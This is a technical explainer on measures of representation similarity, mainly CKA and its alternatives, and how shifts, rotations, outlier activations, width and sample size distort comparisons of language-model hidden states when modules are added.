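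Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) tries to reduce the influence of noise by keeping only the leading principal components of each representation, commonly enough to explain 99% of the variance, before applying CCA. Its score can change abruptly when the variance explained by the leading components crosses that threshold. At $s=9$, the first feature has 98.8% of the host's variance, so SVCCA keeps both features and returns 0.854. At $s=10$, the share is 99.01%, so SVCCA drops the host's second feature, which the module edits, and returns the maximum score of 1.

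Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the directions but weights each correlation by how much of $X$ lies along it:

$$\mathrm{PWCCA} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j \frac{|\langle Xw_i,\, X_{:,j}\rangle|}{\|Xw_i\|}$$

$X_{:,j}$ is the $j$-th feature of $X$. The weights come from $X$ alone, so swapping the two representations can change the score. Rotating $X$ can also change the score, because the formula takes absolute values one feature at a time.

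Both variants can also be numerically unstable. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, left both out of several experiments because results varied between random batches and the computation sometimes failed. They attribute this to strongly correlated features and batches with about as many examples as features.

Linear regression predicts one representation from the other and reports the share of variance explained:

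$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_W\|Y-XW\|_F^2}{\|Y\|_F^2}$$

with both matrices centred. It ignores any invertible map of the predictor $X$, but only rotations and uniform scaling of the target $Y$. This asymmetry is useful for testing a module. Suppose the host has the features $[a,b]$ and the module appends $3c$, the addition that brought CKA down to 0.155. Predicting the "on" states from the "off" states gives an $R^2$ of 0.18, but predicting in the opposite direction gives 1. The pair of scores shows that the module added something and removed nothing that a linear map could recover, which no symmetric score can do. The fit needs held-out examples, since with fewer examples than features a regression can usually match any target.

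Orthogonal Procrustes distance is stricter. It allows only a rotation or reflection $Q$, and then measures what is left of the difference:

$$\min_Q\|XQ-Y\|_F = \sqrt{\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\|X^\top Y\|_*}$$

The nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. In the usual version of Procrustes distance, the researcher first centres both matrices and scales each to $\|\cdot\|_F=1$, so the distance ranges from 0 to $\sqrt2$ and, like CKA, ignores shifts, rotations and uniform scaling. CKA gives more weight to directions with large spread, because its numerator adds up the squares of the same singular values. A matching direction with ten times the spread counts a hundred times as much in Procrustes distance, but ten thousand times as much in CKA.

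Procrustes distance without the scaling is also useful in an on/off comparison. If it is much smaller than $\|Y-X\|_F$ on the same centred data, most of the displacement was a rotation. In the four-input case the two distances are equal, so rotation explains none of the edit.

### Comparing tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) needs no fitting, because it correlates the two representations' tables of dissimilarities:

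$$\mathrm{RSA} = \mathrm{corr}\big(v(S_X),\, v(S_Y)\big)$$

Here $v$ lists the entries below the diagonal of a dissimilarity table $S$. The researcher chooses both the dissimilarity and the correlation, so "RSA" names a family of measures. With Euclidean distances and a rank correlation, RSA ignores any change that preserves the order of the distances, including shifts, rotations and uniform scaling. With the squared distances and the centring described earlier, it becomes linear CKA.

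Distance correlation centres the tables as CKA does but uses plain distances in place of squared ones, so large distances count for less. If $A$ and $B$ are the two centred tables, then

$$\mathrm{dCor} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}B_{ij}^2}}$$

These measures give the following values for the four-input case. An unchanged representation scores 0 on the two distances and 1 on the other measures.

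| Measure | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.632 | 0.922 | 0.99985 |
| Distance correlation | 0.812 | 0.931 | 0.997 |
| Mean per-token cosine | 0.828 | 0.922 | 0.995 |
| Regression, predicting "on" from "off" | 0.667 | 0.833 | 0.990 |
| PWCCA | 0.854 | 0.902 | 0.973 |
| CCA, mean correlation | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.854 |
| SVCCA, 99% of variance | 0.854 | 0.854 | 1 |
| RSA, rank correlation of distances | 0 | 0.849 | 0.849 |
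| Relative displacement (distance) | 0.707 | 0.447 | 0.0995 |
| Procrustes, scaled (distance) | 0.606 | 0.417 | 0.099 |

CKA gives the edited feature little weight at $s=10$ because its variance is small, while CCA gives it as much weight as the large feature. No row is the correct one, because these formulas contain no information about whether the host uses the edited feature.

### Comparing neighbours

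Mutual nearest neighbours reduces each representation to a list of the $k$ closest inputs to every input. If $\mathcal N_X(i)$ and $\mathcal N_Y(i)$ are the lists for input $i$, the score is the average share of neighbours that they have in common:

$$\mathrm{MutualNN} = \frac1N\sum_i\frac{|\mathcal N_X(i)\cap\mathcal N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

Centered kernel nearest-neighbor alignment (CKNNA) is CKA restricted to shared nearest neighbours. It sets entry $(i, j)$ of both Gram matrices to zero unless input $j$ is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of input $i$ in both representations, then applies the CKA formula. As $k$ approaches $N-1$, where $N$ is the number of inputs, CKNNA becomes ordinary CKA.

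Neither measure captures the large-scale layout. Soares and colleagues give an example with three tight, well-separated clusters, with the third near the first. Moving the whole third cluster next to the second changes no input's close neighbours, so both scores stay at 1 if $k$ is one less than the cluster size. Both measures can also miss small-scale changes. In the four-input case at $s=10$, every input keeps the same nearest neighbour, so the overlap at $k=1$ is 1 even though the module has merged inputs 3 and 4.

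Neighbour overlap and CKA can disagree even when both representations rank the distances between inputs in the same order. For example, if one representation places four inputs on a line at 0, 1, 3 and 7, the distances between them are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7. A second representation, in three dimensions, can change each distance $d$ to $10+d/10$, so that the distances run from 10.1 to 10.7. Their order is unchanged, so every input keeps the same $k$ nearest neighbours and the overlap is 1 for every $k$. Linear CKA is only 0.63, because inputs that lay along one line are now almost equally far apart. With 1,000 inputs on a line, the same kind of change could reduce CKA to about 0.03.

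Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, call the function that converts one set of distances into the other a monotone link. They write the squared distances in the second representation as $D_Y=\phi(D_X)+R$, where $\phi$ is the link and $R$ is whatever the link leaves unexplained. When both effects are small, there are many inputs and the entries of $R$ behave like independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$,

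$$1-\mathrm{CKA}\;\approx\;\big(1-\mathrm{CKA}(D_X,\phi(D_X))\big)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\varsigma^2}$$

where $\varsigma$ is the spread of the centred $\phi(D_X)$, and CKA of distance tables means CKA of the Gram matrices they determine. The first term can lower CKA even if $R$ is zero. Neighbour overlap ignores the link and falls only when $R$ carries inputs into or out of the lists of nearest neighbours.

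This matters most for separately trained models. In a simplified model of contrastive learning, which trains a network to place related inputs close together, Shi and colleagues prove that two learners with different training objectives can have the same order of distances but a CKA below 1. A low CKA between a model with a memory and one without could likewise mean that training stretched the distances differently. High neighbour overlap would suggest this.

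Conversely, CKA can be close to 1 even when neighbours differ. A CKA of exactly 1 rules this out, because all the distances are then proportional and all the neighbours must match. Soares and colleagues construct two clusters and shuffle the inputs within one of them. As the clusters move apart, CKA approaches 1, even though the shuffling has destroyed the arrangement inside that cluster.

### Comparing the order of distances

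The two measures that Soares and colleagues propose keep only comparisons between distances. The triplet similarity index (TSI) is the share of triplets for which both representations agree on which of two inputs is closer to a third:

$$\mathrm{TSI} = P\big[\mathrm{sign}(d_X(i,j)-d_X(i,k)) = \mathrm{sign}(d_Y(i,j)-d_Y(i,k))\big]$$

The quadruplet index (QSI) does the same for two separate pairs, comparing the distance from $i$ to $j$ with the distance from $k$ to $l$. With Euclidean distance, both indices are unchanged by shifts, rotations, uniform scaling and any transformation of the distances that preserves their order. A TSI of 0.8 means that 80% of the comparisons agree. Unrelated representations score about 0.5 on average if ties are rare, whatever the width or the number of examples.

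Only QSI can detect a change of scale confined to one region. For example, if the last of the points 0, 1, $D$ and $D+2$ moves to $D+1$, where $D$ is large, the others remain in the same order of closeness from each point, so TSI is 1. But the gap between the last two points, which was larger than the gap between the first two, is now equal to it, and this contributes to a QSI of only 1/3. In the four-input case, TSI is 0.667 at both $s=2$ and $s=10$, since a third of the comparisons become ties. Like CCA, TSI still detects the edit when the other feature grows.

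Sampling makes both indices cheap. About 18,400 random triplets are enough to estimate TSI to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however large the dataset.

Soares and colleagues also tested how the measures respond to outliers. They compared a set of representations with a copy in which they had moved 2% of the points in random directions. They did this first with 1,000 synthetic points and then with a vision transformer's representations of 10,000 images. As they moved these points further, CKA, CKNNA and mutual-neighbour overlap fell almost to zero. TSI stayed at about 0.94 on the synthetic data, where about 94% of triplets contain no moved point.

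The neighbour measures failed because their usual code ranks neighbours by dot product. A very long vector has a huge dot product with many other vectors, so it enters their neighbour lists however far away it is. With Euclidean distance, both measures stayed near 1 in the same test. The synthetic test had 20 outliers, and about half of them would have a large positive dot product with a typical point, enough to fill all ten places in its list when $k=10$. Soares and colleagues attribute the collapse to a single outlier that enters most lists, but one outlier can take only one place in each. It could remove at most a tenth of most points' overlap with $k=10$, though it could remove all of it with $k=1$.

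### How the measures rank on language models

In *ReSi* (2024), Klabunde, Wald and colleagues ran 24 measures through six tests on language, image and graph models. The language models were BERT, its smaller relative ALBERT and the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2. The researchers fine-tuned them to classify film reviews by sentiment (the SST2 dataset) and to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

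Two tests checked whether models with less similar representations also differ more in accuracy or in their individual predictions. Three used groups of models trained on data with different amounts of random labels, misleading shortcuts (an extra token that gives away the label) or altered words. A good measure should score models from the same group as more similar than models from different groups. The last test checked whether similarity falls as layers get further apart.

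Linear CKA ranked first overall on language, but eighth on images and eleventh on graphs. For language models, Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or distance correlation. The detailed results for BERT on the film reviews are more mixed:

| Measure | Predictions | Random labels | Shortcuts | Altered words | Layer distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
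| Distance correlation | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| RSA | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Cosine after Procrustes alignment | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| Linear regression | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| SVCCA | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| PWCCA | −0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Neighbour overlap (Jaccard) | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.96 |

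The first and last columns are rank correlations. The middle three are areas under a precision-recall curve, where 1 means perfect separation of the groups. Random guessing would give about 0.29 for labels and shortcuts and 0.44 for altered words. For the Jaccard version of neighbour overlap, Klabunde and colleagues found the neighbours by cosine similarity, then divided the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct inputs on the two lists.

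CKA was not the best of the 24 measures in any of these columns or in the accuracy test, where its correlation was −0.06. It came first overall on language because it did reasonably well across many tests and models. The shortcut column is especially relevant to added modules because it concerns whether two models rely on different features. In that column, CKA did only slightly better than chance, and neighbour overlap did much better.

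These rankings apply mainly to separately trained models. Klabunde and colleagues fine-tuned each BERT from a different pretrained copy, and outside the layer test, they compared only final hidden layers. They did not compare one model with a component switched on and off, so a high rank in ReSi is no reason to prefer CKA to displacement for that comparison.

### Matching the measure to the comparison

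The before/after column assumes that training moved the host's weights. If the host stayed frozen, the on/off column applies.

| Measure | On/off | Before/after | Separately trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative displacement | First choice for the size of the change | Usable if coordinates have drifted little | Not meaningful |
| Per-token cosine | Finds which tokens changed direction | Usable on the same condition | Not meaningful |
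| Linear CKA, distance correlation | Detect rearrangement, but can miss edits to low-variance features | Suitable | Suitable, including for matching layers |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | Shows how much of the displacement is rotation | Suitable | Suitable as a check on CKA |
| Linear regression, both directions | Separates added information from lost information | Suitable | Suitable with held-out examples |
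| CCA, SVCCA, PWCCA | Rarely needed | Rarely needed | Layer matching, with many more examples than features |
| RSA with ranks, TSI, QSI | Detect changes in the order of distances | Suitable | Suitable when the scale of distances may differ |
| Mutual neighbours, CKNNA | Detect local changes | Suitable | Suitable with Euclidean or cosine distance |

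## Which changes does CKA miss or exaggerate?

CKA ignores shifts, rotations and uniform scaling. This suits comparisons of separately trained models, where such differences often mean nothing. But when a module is added to a model whose weights are fixed, the later layers are already fitted to particular coordinates, so the same changes can alter the output. CKA also gives most weight to the directions with the most variance, so a few extreme values can hide an important change or make a harmless one look drastic.

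### Shifts, rotations and scaling in a fixed host

Suppose a host model represents four inputs as (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Its output step produces "yes" if the first feature is positive and "no" if it is negative. The table shows the effects of a module that changes the hidden states while the output step stays the same.

| Module's effect | Answers | Linear CKA | Relative displacement |
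|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes, yes, no, no | 1 | 0 |
| Adds (3, 0) to every state | yes, yes, yes, yes | 1 | 2.12 |
| Rotates every state by 90° clockwise | yes, no, yes, no | 1 | 1.41 |
| Rotates every state by 180° | no, no, yes, yes | 1 | 2 |
| Doubles every state | yes, yes, no, no | 1 | 1 |

Three of these modules change the answers, and CKA doesn't detect any of them.

The shift escapes because centring removes it, however large it is, as *Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models* (2025) notes.

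This matters for a result by Usama and Chang on system prompts. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify which of five kinds of prompt a model had received. Its input was the difference between the hidden states with and without the prompt. In 14 models, the probe was right at least 85% of the time at every layer and 97.8% on average, against 21% by chance. CKA at the same layers ranged from 0.88 to 1 and stayed near 1 for safety instructions. Usama and Chang conclude that the models register safety instructions but do not act on them deeply.

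Another possible explanation for the data is that each prompt adds its own fixed vector to every token. The probe could then identify the prompt perfectly and CKA would be exactly 1, but the vector could still affect everything the later layers compute. Usama and Chang computed CKA separately over each query's tokens and averaged the scores over 100 queries, so their average would miss such a shift even if it differed between queries.

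To find out how much of a change CKA has ignored in this way, a researcher can split the displacement. If $e_i = y_i - x_i$ is the change in hidden state $i$ and $\bar e$ is the average change, then

$$\|Y-X\|_F^2 = N\,\|\bar e\|^2 + \sum_i\|e_i-\bar e\|^2$$

CKA does not detect the first term. If that term makes up most of the total, a score near 1 is little evidence of whether the module matters. The researcher can then add $\bar e$ alone to the "off" run and see whether the output changes.

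CKA doesn't detect rotations, so they need a different check. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) notes that separately trained models can implement the same computation in rotated coordinates. But if an added module rotates the hidden states of a frozen language model, the later layers apply their old weights to the wrong features.

Even a very small module can do this. To rotate the output of a weight matrix $W_0$ by $Q$, the LoRA correction must be $BA = (Q-I)W_0$. When $Q$ rotates only one plane, as in the 90° example, $Q-I$ has rank 2, so a rank-2 correction can swap two features, with one sign reversed.

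Displacement and per-token cosine both detect such a rotation. Usama and Chang found a correlation of only 0.03 between CKA and cosine similarity, but 0.99 between CKA and Procrustes distance. They regard the disagreement with cosine as expected, because cosine does not capture relations among tokens. But they compared each model with itself, so the coordinates were shared, and some of the disagreement may reflect real changes that CKA ignores. The agreement with Procrustes distance is weak evidence that CKA catches such changes, because the usual version of that distance ignores the same shifts, rotations and scaling.

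Uniform scaling is less dangerous because most current language models normalise the size of a hidden state before each attention or feed-forward part uses it. The normalisation does not undo the change completely. Suppose a module multiplies the residual stream $h$ by $c$. The next layer receives the same normalised input as before, so it adds the same output $o$, and the stream becomes

$$ch + o = c\left(h + \frac{o}{c}\right)$$

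A later normalisation removes the outer $c$, but the layer's contribution is still $c$ times smaller relative to the rest of the stream. For example, doubling the hidden states halves the next layer's relative contribution.

CKA can also exaggerate a change in size. If the module multiplies only the first of the four states by 10, from (1, 1) to (10, 10), CKA falls to 0.55. Each state still points in the same direction as before, so if the model divides each state by its length before the next layer, that layer receives exactly the same input. Comparing the states after this normalisation avoids the exaggeration.

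### Outlier tokens and features

A language model's hidden states often contain a few very large entries, or activations. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) calls an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median. It found that massive activations start in the first layer's feed-forward network, and that some keep the same size in the same features whatever the input.

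*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes massive activations, which occur at very few tokens, from outlier features, which are large at most tokens. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 had 10 and 25 outlier features, respectively, and none of these features held massive activations.

Centring removes a feature that has the same large value in every row. But if the value is large at one token and ordinary at the others, the feature adds a lot of variance, and CKA then mostly reflects that token.

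For example, take a start token and four ordinary tokens. The start token has the hidden state $(M, 0)$ in both runs. The ordinary tokens have 0 for their first feature, and the module changes their second feature from the pattern $b$ to the uncorrelated pattern $c$ of the earlier four-input case. On the ordinary tokens alone, CKA is 0. With the start token included, it is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{0.64M^4}{0.64M^4+1}$$

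This gives 0.39 for $M = 1$, 0.98 for $M = 3$ and 0.9998 for $M = 10$. One unchanged token can therefore raise the score from its minimum to almost its maximum. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) gives the general rule that CKA approaches the squared cosine between the two representations' first principal components as each component's share of its representation's variance approaches 1.

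Whether this problem arises depends on the choice of rows. Cheng and colleagues used the last token of each named entity, which should exclude most start tokens. But this choice would not exclude features whose values vary widely across ordinary tokens.

The size of the largest activations varies greatly between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured activations of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 at most in Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Where the middle layers had large activations, one or two principal components accounted for 50–90% of the variance. In models without them, it took hundreds of components to account for that much. A CKA of 0.99 can therefore be much weaker evidence of similarity in one host model than in another.

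This might explain part of a difference between models in Usama and Chang's study. They counted a layer as modified if its CKA was below 0.95. By that measure, system prompts modified an average of 3.6% of the layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 68.8% in OLMo-2-7B. They attribute such differences to how each architecture handles instructions, but Qwen's extreme values could also have kept its CKA high, if they occurred among the tokens compared.

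Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on CKA directly in *LastOPD*, where they trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to imitate the larger Qwen3-4B. Before training, CKA between the models' middle layers was already 0.99, although the small model solved 24.5% of the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics test, and the large one solved 82.9%. In the five models they examined, the feature with the largest average magnitude was 32 to 83 times as large as the median feature.

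These features also distorted layer matching. With them included, the best match for each of the small model's layers 1 to 15 was layer 6 of the large model. After Yang and colleagues removed the largest 1% of features from each model, the best matches moved closer to the same relative depth. Layers 16 to 26 of the large model were still not the best match for any layer, and the last layers scored only 0.38 with each other. Raw CKA could similarly distort any estimate of effective depth that relies on it.

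Cosine similarity has the same problem. Yang and colleagues also compared the models' states by cosine, after a projection gave both the same width. Removing the largest features lowered the cosine from 0.88 to 0.29.

### Reducing the influence of outliers

Researchers can leave out the first token, drop the largest features or put all features on a common scale. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) studies how language models respond to altered inputs. Before calculating CKA, it finds the five features with the highest variance in the unaltered run and removes them from both runs.

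Each treatment of the features has a drawback. The table shows the treatments applied to a host with the features $[10a, b]$, except in the last column, where the features are $[10a, 0.01b]$ and the second is tiny noise.

| Treatment | $b$ becomes $b+c$ | $b$ becomes $10b$ | $0.01b$ becomes $0.01c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99985 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Divide each run by its own standard deviations | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
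| Divide both runs by the "off" run's standard deviations | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Drop the largest feature | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Ordinary CKA almost misses the edit in the first column, which merges two inputs, but all three treatments detect it. If each run is standardised by its own standard deviations, however, CKA can no longer detect a module that amplifies one feature tenfold. Using the "off" run's standard deviations for both runs avoids this, so it is the better choice for an on/off comparison. No treatment solves the problem in the last column, where standardising makes harmless noise count as much as the host's main feature. Adding a small positive number to every standard deviation limits that effect.

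Standardising also makes the score depend on the choice of axes, because rotating the hidden states changes which quantities get equal weight. This is acceptable when comparing runs of the same host model, since they share their axes. Separately trained models generally have different axes, so two that differ only by a rotation could score below 1.

Removing outliers can also remove something the model depends on. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested whether these outliers, called massive activations, are a side effect of using one residual stream for several jobs. In the experiment, models with 160 and 290 million parameters had a separate, protected channel for their predictions. The start-token outlier formed again inside that channel, and pressure to keep the channel sparse made it larger. The paper presents this as evidence that massive activations serve a function.

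Yang and colleagues trained a small model to bring its internal states closer to a large model's. Leaving the largest features out of this objective lowered the final MATH-500 score from 11.3% to 5.6% when it was the only objective, and from 55.6% to 45.3% when they also trained on the large model's predictions. These are single runs, and they tested a training objective rather than a similarity score, but they are a reason to report CKA both with and without the outliers and to measure the start token's displacement separately.

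### Moving a subset of the points

An added module may shift some tokens' representations more than others. For example, a gated memory might add a large vector to tokens for which it finds a good match and almost nothing to the rest. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi et al., 2022) derives how this kind of change affects linear CKA.

Let $X$ be centred. A share $\rho$ of its points, the set $S$, stays in place, and all the others move a distance $c$ in one direction. As $c$ grows,

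$$\mathrm{CKA}\;\to\;\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\bar x_S\|^2}{\frac1N\sum_i\|x_i\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$$

where $\bar x_S$ is the average of the points that stayed and PR is the participation ratio of $X$. After a long move, the gap between the two groups accounts for nearly all the variance in the new representation. It then behaves like a single feature with one value for each group, and CKA measures how far the original arrangement followed the same split. If the two groups had the same average in $X$, the limit is 0.

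The formula does not depend on the direction of the move. If the move is perpendicular to all of the next layer's weight vectors, that layer's output stays the same, but CKA falls just as far. In a residual stream, later layers might still use the added vector, so the researcher would have to check them too.

The formula also applies to a single outlier. Suppose the participation ratio is 100 and one of 10,000 points, originally of average length, moves far from the rest. CKA then approaches 0.001, although the other 9,999 points have kept their arrangement. But the point must move about 32 times the average length before it contributes as much to the denominator as all the other points together.

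Davari and colleagues tested the result on 20,000 artificial points, half from each of two neighbouring 1,000-dimensional cubes. They moved one cube away from the other without changing the arrangement of points inside either. Linear CKA quickly fell below 0.2 (the formula gives a limit of about 0.11). RBF CKA also fell at bandwidths of 1 and 0.5 times the median distance. At 0.2 times the median it did not change, but RBF CKA with that bandwidth was much worse at matching layers in the original CKA experiments.

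Another experiment used the hidden states of 10,000 training images from the last layer before an image classifier's output. All the hidden states of one class were moved in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered states fell almost to 0, but the same linear classifier still sorted more than 90% of the images correctly.

In a third experiment, the researchers retrained an image classifier to keep its original outputs while producing a chosen pattern of CKA scores between its layers. Its accuracy was 85.9% before retraining, 85.5% when they maximised the scores between all the layers, and 85.4% when they minimised them. When they made the grid of scores resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot, accuracy was 85.3% to 85.7%. Average accuracy on corrupted images also hardly changed. It was 66.0% originally and between 65.5% and 66.0% in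 the networks with maximised or minimised scores.

No one specified how the retraining should change the scores. In the network with maximised similarity, it moved a group of images from a single class far from the other images, much as the theorem suggests.

The manipulation sometimes reduced accuracy. Minimising the similarity between all layers lowered a vision transformer's accuracy from 88.7% to 85.2%, and with one setting of RBF CKA it lowered the image classifier's accuracy from 85.9% to 81.7%. CKA measured the geometry correctly in these experiments, since the retrained networks did arrange the images differently. The results show that a large change in CKA need not mean a large change in behaviour. However, they come from deliberately manipulated image models, so they do not show how often an ordinary module causes such a mismatch.

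### Deletions that reduce accuracy

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, examined cases where the CKA score barely changes even though the representation has lost something useful. They argue that a similarity measure should be sensitive to changes that affect what a model can do, and only to those.

To test the first requirement, they deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, starting with those of least variance, and measured how well a linear probe could still classify the sentiment of film reviews. They counted the change as detectable once the distance between the altered and original representations exceeded the average distance between BERT models trained from different random seeds.

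| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point (originally 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not show a meaningful change until only about 23 of the 768 components in a BERT layer remained. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

PWCCA failed the second requirement. Its distance between layer 7 of one BERT and layer 7 of another was larger than its distance between layer 7 and any other layer of the first model, so a different random seed changed the PWCCA distance more than a large difference in depth did. CKA could distinguish layer 7 of the second model from layers 4 and 10 of the first. Procrustes could distinguish layers only when they were four or five apart.

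Ding and colleagues then tested both requirements together. In each group of models, they took the representation with the best accuracy as a reference and calculated the rank correlation between every other representation's distance from it and its gap in accuracy. These are the results for language models:

| What varied | Accuracy compared | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Probe: does a sentence answer a question? | 0.876 | 0.862 | 0.763 |
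| Pretraining seed and layer | Probe: film-review sentiment | 0.905 | 0.890 | 0.829 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | Probe: film-review sentiment | 0.751 | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs that defeat a word-overlap shortcut | 0.462 | 0.551 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.227 | 0.243 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.122 | 0.071 | 0.031 |

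CKA did best when the layer varied and worst when the researchers deleted components. None of the measures was very useful in the last two rows.

The 97% figure depends on using the usual distance between independently trained models as the reference. An on/off comparison has a much stricter reference, because two runs with identical settings should differ only by rounding, so a researcher could use CKA to detect a far smaller deletion. For separately trained models, variation between seeds is the right reference, and CKA's insensitivity is a serious limitation.

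A probe also shows only what a linear classifier can extract. BERT itself may not have used the deleted information.

### Do these failures make CKA unreliable?

Davari and colleagues see CKA's failures as a reason to use several measures and to state what kind of similarity each one captures. They say they do not intend to cast doubt on CKA or on earlier work that used it. Some of the transformations they studied may not occur in many applications, but they urge particular caution when researchers do not know or control how a model was produced.

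This defence of CKA is reasonable in general but weaker for added modules. Adapters and lookup memories work by adding vectors to hidden states. Adding a similar vector to every token is a shift, which CKA ignores, and adding a large vector to some tokens is the kind of change that Davari and colleagues found CKA exaggerates. A researcher can't assume that these cases are rare without looking at what the module adds.

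The best evidence that CKA can still locate important changes comes from activation patching by Usama and Chang. In a run with a system prompt, they replaced the hidden states at the five lowest-CKA layers with those from a run without the prompt, then did the same for the five highest-CKA layers. For ten coding questions, they measured how much each replacement changed the share of answer lines that looked like code. Replacing the low-CKA layers had the larger effect in 16 of 17 models. In the three largest models, the share changed by more than 0.42 for those layers and by less than 0.03 for the high-CKA layers. Models with more modified layers also tended to give answers that varied more from prompt to prompt, with a rank correlation of 0.76 across the 17 models.

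This supports using CKA to find where a large effect occurs. It is much weaker evidence that a high score means no effect, because the test measured only code formatting. Safety instructions, for which CKA stayed near 1, could affect whether a model refuses a request without changing how much code it writes.

Even when CKA detects a change, it can't show what kind of change it was. Usama and Chang compared safety instructions with a prompt telling the model that it had no restrictions. The pattern of CKA scores across layers was nearly the same for both, with an average correlation of 0.997 in 14 models, and they call the two kinds of instruction "computationally indistinguishable" at this level of measurement. But a small change and its exact opposite get almost the same CKA score. Adding a small $E$ to the hidden states lowers the score as much as subtracting it, apart from negligible terms,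 and if $E$ is the same vector for every token, neither lowers it at all. The two prompts' scores could therefore match even if one pushed the model towards refusing requests and the other pushed it away from refusing.

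## How do width, depth and sample size distort the comparison?

When layers are wide and examples are few, two unrelated sets of hidden states can have a linear CKA close to 1, which makes a module's effect look smaller than it is. Depth also distorts the comparison, because the more layers two models have, the more similar their best-matching pair of layers will look by chance.

### Chance similarity in wide layers

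In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined whether CKA can show that one language model derives from another. They first calculated CKA between two unrelated matrices of random numbers, using 200 examples and a width of 8,192, and got a score of 0.976.

A short calculation gives the same number. Let $X$ and $Y$ each have $n$ rows and $d$ columns of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. (Centring changes little here.) A diagonal entry of the Gram matrix $K$ is the inner product of a hidden state with itself, a sum of $d$ squares, so it is about $d$. An off-diagonal entry is a sum of $d$ products that are as often negative as positive, so it averages 0 and its square averages $d$. The same holds for $L$. In the numerator of CKA, the off-diagonal products cancel on average and only the diagonal remains, while the denominator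 keeps both:

$$\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}\approx nd^2, \qquad \sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2\approx nd^2+n^2d$$

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{nd^2}{nd^2+n^2d}=\frac{d}{n+d}$$

For $d=8192$ and $n=200$, this is 8,192/8,392, or 0.976. The score is high because every example resembles itself in both representations, and in a wide layer with few examples, these self-similarities outweigh the other entries in the two Gram matrices.

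| Examples | Width 768 | Width 2,560 | Width 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) quotes an approximation that also covers unequal widths, taken from earlier work on the RV coefficient. It gives $d/(n+d+1)$ for equal widths, and 0.76 for widths of 2,560 and 4,096 with 1,000 examples.

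The features of a real hidden state are correlated and differ in variance, which lowers the chance level. Shi and colleagues give the exact average of raw CKA when the examples of one model are randomly re-paired with those of the other:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}]=\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(K)\,\mathrm{PR}(L)}}{n-1}$$

PR is the participation ratio of each centred Gram matrix. The formula holds because shuffling the examples moves diagonal entries of $L$ only to other diagonal positions. Averaged over all shuffles, each diagonal position holds the mean diagonal entry and each off-diagonal position holds the mean off-diagonal entry, so the products of matching entries of $K$ and $L$ sum to $\mathrm{tr}(K)\,\mathrm{tr}(L)/(n-1)$.

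The participation ratio measured on $n$ examples cannot exceed $n-1$, so it is too low when $n$ is small. If $\gamma$ is the participation ratio that both layers would have with unlimited examples, the chance level is about $\gamma/(n+\gamma)$. Here $\gamma$ replaces the width, which it equals only if the features are uncorrelated and have the same variance. The final layer of the medium-sized GPT-2 has a width of 1,024 but a participation ratio of only 1.17. With 1,000 examples, its chance level is about 0.001, not the 0.51 that its width would give.

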